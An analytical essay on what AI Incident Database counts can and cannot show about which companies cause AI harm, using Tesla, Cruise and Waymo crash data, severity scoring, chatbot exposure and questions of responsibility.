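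News coverage probably exaggerates large companies' share of the harms that outsiders can easily see, such as crashes and embarrassing chatbot answers. It may well understate their share of slow harms on platforms with billions of users.

### Why collect from the news at all

Reporting laws would not currently produce a better public list. The EU's AI Act provides for reporting serious incidents to authorities, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that nobody has to combine or publish the reports, and that the legal definition excludes many harms most people would call serious. California's law covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious events, and does not require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, no jurisdiction outside the EU, California and New York had required AI-specific incident reports, and New York's law does not take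 effect until 2027.

Relying on companies' own disclosures would introduce a different bias. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so ranking companies by the violations they disclose could put the most careful one at the top. Allaham and colleagues argue that journalists are structurally independent and can uncover harms that companies have reasons not to publicize. Investigative reporters helped expose the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to families being falsely accused of fraud.

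News-based entries are also easy to check, because anyone can open the articles behind an incident and dispute the editors' choice of developer. The AIID covers many kinds of harm that have no specialized register. In August 2026, Australia's ABC reported that an AI tool for writing medical notes had added a false claim of illegal drug use to a patient's record. Australia had no law requiring AI incident reports as of May 2026, so the AIID would probably have no entry for this case if the patient had not told a reporter.

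## Whether more incidents mean more harm or less safe products

It is tempting to read a ranking of companies by AIID incidents as a list of who does the most damage. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

- P1: Each entry is a harm.
- P2: A company's share of the entries is roughly its share of the harm.
- P3: The company linked to an entry is responsible for it.
- Conclusion: A few firms cause most AI harm.

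The top five companies account for between a fifth and a little over a third of the AIID's incidents, so it is too strong to conclude that a few firms cause most AI harm. The weaker conclusion that they cause a surprisingly large part of it is easier to defend.

A product with a billion users can do more harm in total than one with a thousand and still be far safer for each user, so greater total harm would not mean that those firms' products are less safe.

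### Entries and harms

P1 is false as stated, because the AIID accepts allegations and near harms. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and defines an incident to include events that could have caused harm but did not. There is good reason to record such events, even though they add nothing to total harm, because a near miss can expose the same fault as an accident and so be just as useful for preventing the next one.

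Each entry that does involve harm adds one to a count, but the harm varies enormously, as three examples from *From Incidents to Insights* show. In Incident 319, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck in Indiana and a woman died. In Incident 901, scammers posing as Brad Pitt allegedly took $850,000 from a French interior decorator. In Incident 462, the streaming site Twitch suspended an AI-generated sitcom over a transphobic and homophobic segment.

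Severity scores could help show whether more incidents mean more harm. For MIT's AI Incident Tracker, Arcola AI uses a language model to rate the severity of every AIID incident across 13 categories of harm. An earlier version from the MIT AI Risk Initiative had 10 categories, separated direct from indirect harm, and gave a confidence rating for each analysis. Users can filter for incidents above a chosen level, and levels 4 and up mean severe or catastrophic harm.

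The findings MIT publishes alongside the tracker compare years and types of incident, not developers, so they do not show whether Tesla's or OpenAI's incidents are worse than average. Comparing developers would also require deciding how many minor harms equal a death. If firm A has ten minor incidents and firm B has one fatal incident, firm A's record is worse if a death counts as five minor harms, but firm B's is worse if a death counts as a hundred.

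Mandatory reporting does not solve the severity problem and can make it worse. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined driverless-car crashes that companies had to report to US regulators between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 977 events. They kept 736 after excluding those on private property, those with a human driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of the 736 to the police.

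AIID counts probably track harm better than a register of every vehicle contact would. Journalists seldom write about scraped bumpers, so the average crash in the AIID is likely to be much more serious than the average crash in such a register.

### Shares of entries and shares of harm

Car crashes offer a rare check on P2, because US law requires companies to report many of them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver has to stay alert. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a report if such a system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to the hospital, set off an airbag, or involved hitting a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

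In June 2023 Surfshark found 40 Tesla incidents in the AIID. US regulatory data at that time showed at least 736 Autopilot crashes since 2019, with 17 deaths, according to the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Linked to Hundreds of Crashes and 17 Deaths*. (The IIHS study also ended up with 736 crashes, by coincidence.) Even if all 40 entries were separate crashes from those years, the AIID would have included about one in 18 of the 736 crashes.

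The gap has since widened. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026), an analysis of the federal files through June 2026, found 3,763 Tesla crashes, including 1,043 in 2025 and 826 in the first half of 2026. That leaves 1,894 through the end of 2024. In March 2025 the AIID had 41 Tesla crashes, according to *From Incidents to Insights*, or about one for every 46 in the federal files through 2024. The AIID's true share is probably somewhat higher, because the 41 include only crashes that harmed users and for which Tesla was both developer and deployer. In July 2026 Tesla reported another 236 crashes, its highest monthly figure so far, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026).

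Some of these crashes may not qualify for the AIID. The regulator asks only whether the system was on shortly before the crash, while AIID editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. But some crashes never reach an editor. Four of the July crashes were fatal. Lambert matched the federal records to local reports and found that the public had not learned that a driver-assistance system was on in any of the four. In one of them, in Upper Marlboro, Maryland, a Tesla working as a rideshare turned left in front of a motorcycle, killing both people on the motorcycle and a passenger in the car. Without knowing that the system was on, someone reading about the crash in the news would have had no reason to submit it to the AIID.

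The AIID's coverage does not look equal across companies, which weakens one defence of P2, that low coverage does not distort shares if it is equal for every company. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) attributes 50 police-reportable crashes to Cruise, and the AIID had 12 Cruise incidents in May 2024. The AIID therefore covered up to 24 percent of Cruise's crashes, compared with about 5 percent of Tesla's in 2023. The comparison is crude, because the reporting thresholds differ and some of Cruise's 12 incidents may not have been crashes. Still, it suggests that the AIID understates Tesla's crash total relative to Cruise's. The ratio of Tesla's total to Cruise's was about 3 to 1 in the AIID and about 15 to 1 in the crash data.

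The federal data have selection bias too. NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Other manufacturers may never hear of a crash unless the owner contacts them. By Electrek's count, Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of reported driver-assistance crashes, and an unknown part of that share is due to how much data its cars send. But Senator Markey's office wrote in a letter about Tesla's data that the worst crashes may be undercounted, because a car whose communication system is destroyed in a crash may send Tesla nothing.

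Coverage can be much better than this. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. If the other 9 percent are missing, Manski's bounds on any category's share of all collisions are only 9 percentage points apart.

### Incidents per car and per mile

Comparing the safety of companies' products requires an incident rate, which is the number of incidents divided by exposure, or how much people use the system. Even a perfect count of harms would not show whose products are less safe.

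Tesla and Cruise show how much this can matter. In November 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles, as Krisher (2023), in *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*, reported. NHTSA's recall notice gives the same number. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), from that December, puts the number of cars in its Autopilot recall at 2,031,220. Combining these figures with Agarwal and Nene's 2024 count gives:

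| | Cruise | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents as deployer, May 2024 | 12 | 39 |
| Vehicles in the late-2023 recall | 950 | 2,031,220 |
| Incidents per 100,000 vehicles | 1,263 | 1.9 |

Tesla has three times as many incidents as Cruise, but Cruise has about 660 times as many per vehicle. Some of the per-vehicle difference is due to publicity. If Cruise's crashes were four to five times as likely as Tesla's to become database entries, as the figures above suggest, adjusting for that lowers the ratio to about 150.

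The gap would shrink further if the rates were per mile instead of per vehicle. A robotaxi may drive for much of the day, while a private car is mostly parked and its owner may hardly use Autopilot. The gap would close completely only if the average Cruise car had driven 150 times as many automated miles as the average Tesla. That seems unlikely, but nobody outside the companies can check. IIHS had no mileage for Cruise, and Electrek notes that Tesla publishes no mileage data that outsiders can audit.

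The comparison is also rough because the cars have different levels of automation. Cruise's robotaxis were Level 4, meaning the system can do all the driving under certain conditions, although some of the 950 were test cars with a human supervisor. A Tesla driver can catch many of the system's mistakes before they cause a crash, so Tesla's rate reflects both the car and the driver. Drivers also add risks, because supervising a partly automated car is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much, according to IIHS.

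A rate is more useful when it has a measured exposure and a comparison group. Waymo publishes one for its own cars, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate. If each of the 180 had its own AIID entry, Waymo would have far more entries than any company in Agarwal and Nene's table.

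The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's researchers used police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human figure to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74 percent.

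This is a company's analysis of its own product, but the IIHS study had a similar result. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The result varied by city, from 76 percent fewer in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo had the most police-reportable crashes of any company in the study, with 89, but it was also the only one with good evidence that its cars crash less than people do.

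Chatbots have no measure of exposure as convenient as miles driven. OpenAI said in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) that it has 1.2 billion weekly users, but weekly users are a poor measure of exposure because one person may ask for a recipe while another talks to ChatGPT for hours every night. Dividing OpenAI's incident count by its users would give a tiny number that mostly reflects how few chatbot harms make the news. If its products seriously harmed one user in a million each week, that would be 1,200 people a week, about eight times the number of incidents the AIID added for all companies from May through July 2026.

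### Who is responsible

P3 is most plausible when a company's own system fails. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a case from November 2024 in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But a company's system can be involved in an incident without being at fault. Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of who caused them, and Teoh and colleagues found that driverless cars were unlikely to be the main contributor to their crashes.

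Misuse is a harder case, because someone other than the toolmaker chose to do the harm. MIT reports that the proportion of AIID incidents caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The best defense of P3 here is that a toolmaker shares the blame for misuse it could easily have prevented. That is often reasonable, but it has to be argued case by case, and the AIID's fields don't distinguish toolmakers that share the blame from those that don't. In one incident that Allmendinger and colleagues discuss, hackers exploited a Meta AI system, and the AIID lists both the hackers and Meta as deployers.

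A social network that hosts harmful material such as a deepfake did not make it and may not have known about it, but the network's recommendation algorithm is itself an AI system. NewsGuard found that TikTok's "For You" feed showed new users other people's videos containing false claims about the war in Ukraine within an hour of their signing up (Incident 185).

Incident counts can understate a platform's role in harm. *From Incidents to Insights*, by Isabel Richards, Claire Benn and Miri Zilka, argues that social media companies help hide who is behind deepfakes by letting people post them under pseudonyms without giving a source. The AIID may then have no known developer or deployer to list, and the incident isn't added to the platform's count. The researchers found that efforts to change the law after these cases focused almost entirely on holding the perpetrator responsible.

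They also looked at whether companies respond to incidents. AIID editors had tagged 163 of the reports as responses, spread over 48 incidents. Only five of the responses were official, proactive statements by a developer or deployer. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Most of the other responses were reactions from people such as victims and legislators, or comments that companies gave when journalists or regulators asked.

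Having an obvious company to blame did not seem to make a response more likely. The same organization was both developer and deployer in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. When other businesses deployed a big company's language model, the researchers found no response from the big company. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4 percent of the database but 29 percent of those with a tagged response, because parents, schools and lawmakers responded.

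This evidence is thin, because the gap between 45 and 33 percent amounts to five or six incidents out of 48, and a company may have responded without anyone submitting or tagging the statement. The researchers only tentatively conclude that organizations get better answers than individual users do. In one of their examples, Microsoft opened an inquiry within a month of an incident that harmed an organization but answered Tay's users with a blog post. Still, the low total makes it hard to argue that being named in the AIID puts much pressure on a company to explain itself.

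### What a raw count is good for

Incident reports can reveal a recurring problem even when the incident rate is unknown. NHTSA collects crash reports to look for safety defects and does not ask companies how many miles their cars drove. Before Tesla's Autopilot recall, it reviewed 956 crashes in which the system was allegedly in use and focused on 322, according to AARP. Those included frontal crashes and cases in which Autopilot may have turned off unexpectedly. A group of similar crashes is a reason to look for a common cause, whether or not the cars crash more often per mile than others.

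A sudden rise in one company's reports is weaker evidence that its product has become less safe. Tesla's reported crashes rose from 476 in the first half of 2025 to 826 in the first half of 2026, but Electrek notes that people were driving more miles with the system on, so the rate per mile may have fallen. The rise is a good reason to ask Tesla for the mileage figures needed to calculate that rate.

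The AIID can reveal clusters too, though its news articles seldom have the technical detail needed to explain them. Its Tesla entries include several collisions with parked emergency vehicles. After one of these, with a police car in California, a journalist noted that it was the third reported case and asked why Tesla was allowed to sell an unfinished system. *From Incidents to Insights* also found seven incidents in which police used ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire by sound. In one, a man in Chicago spent almost a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the murder case against him for lack of evidence. A small team of editors submitted many of the reports about police technology, so the seven incidents are weak evidence of how ShotSpotter compares with other products, but they are enough to justify checking how reliable its evidence is in court.
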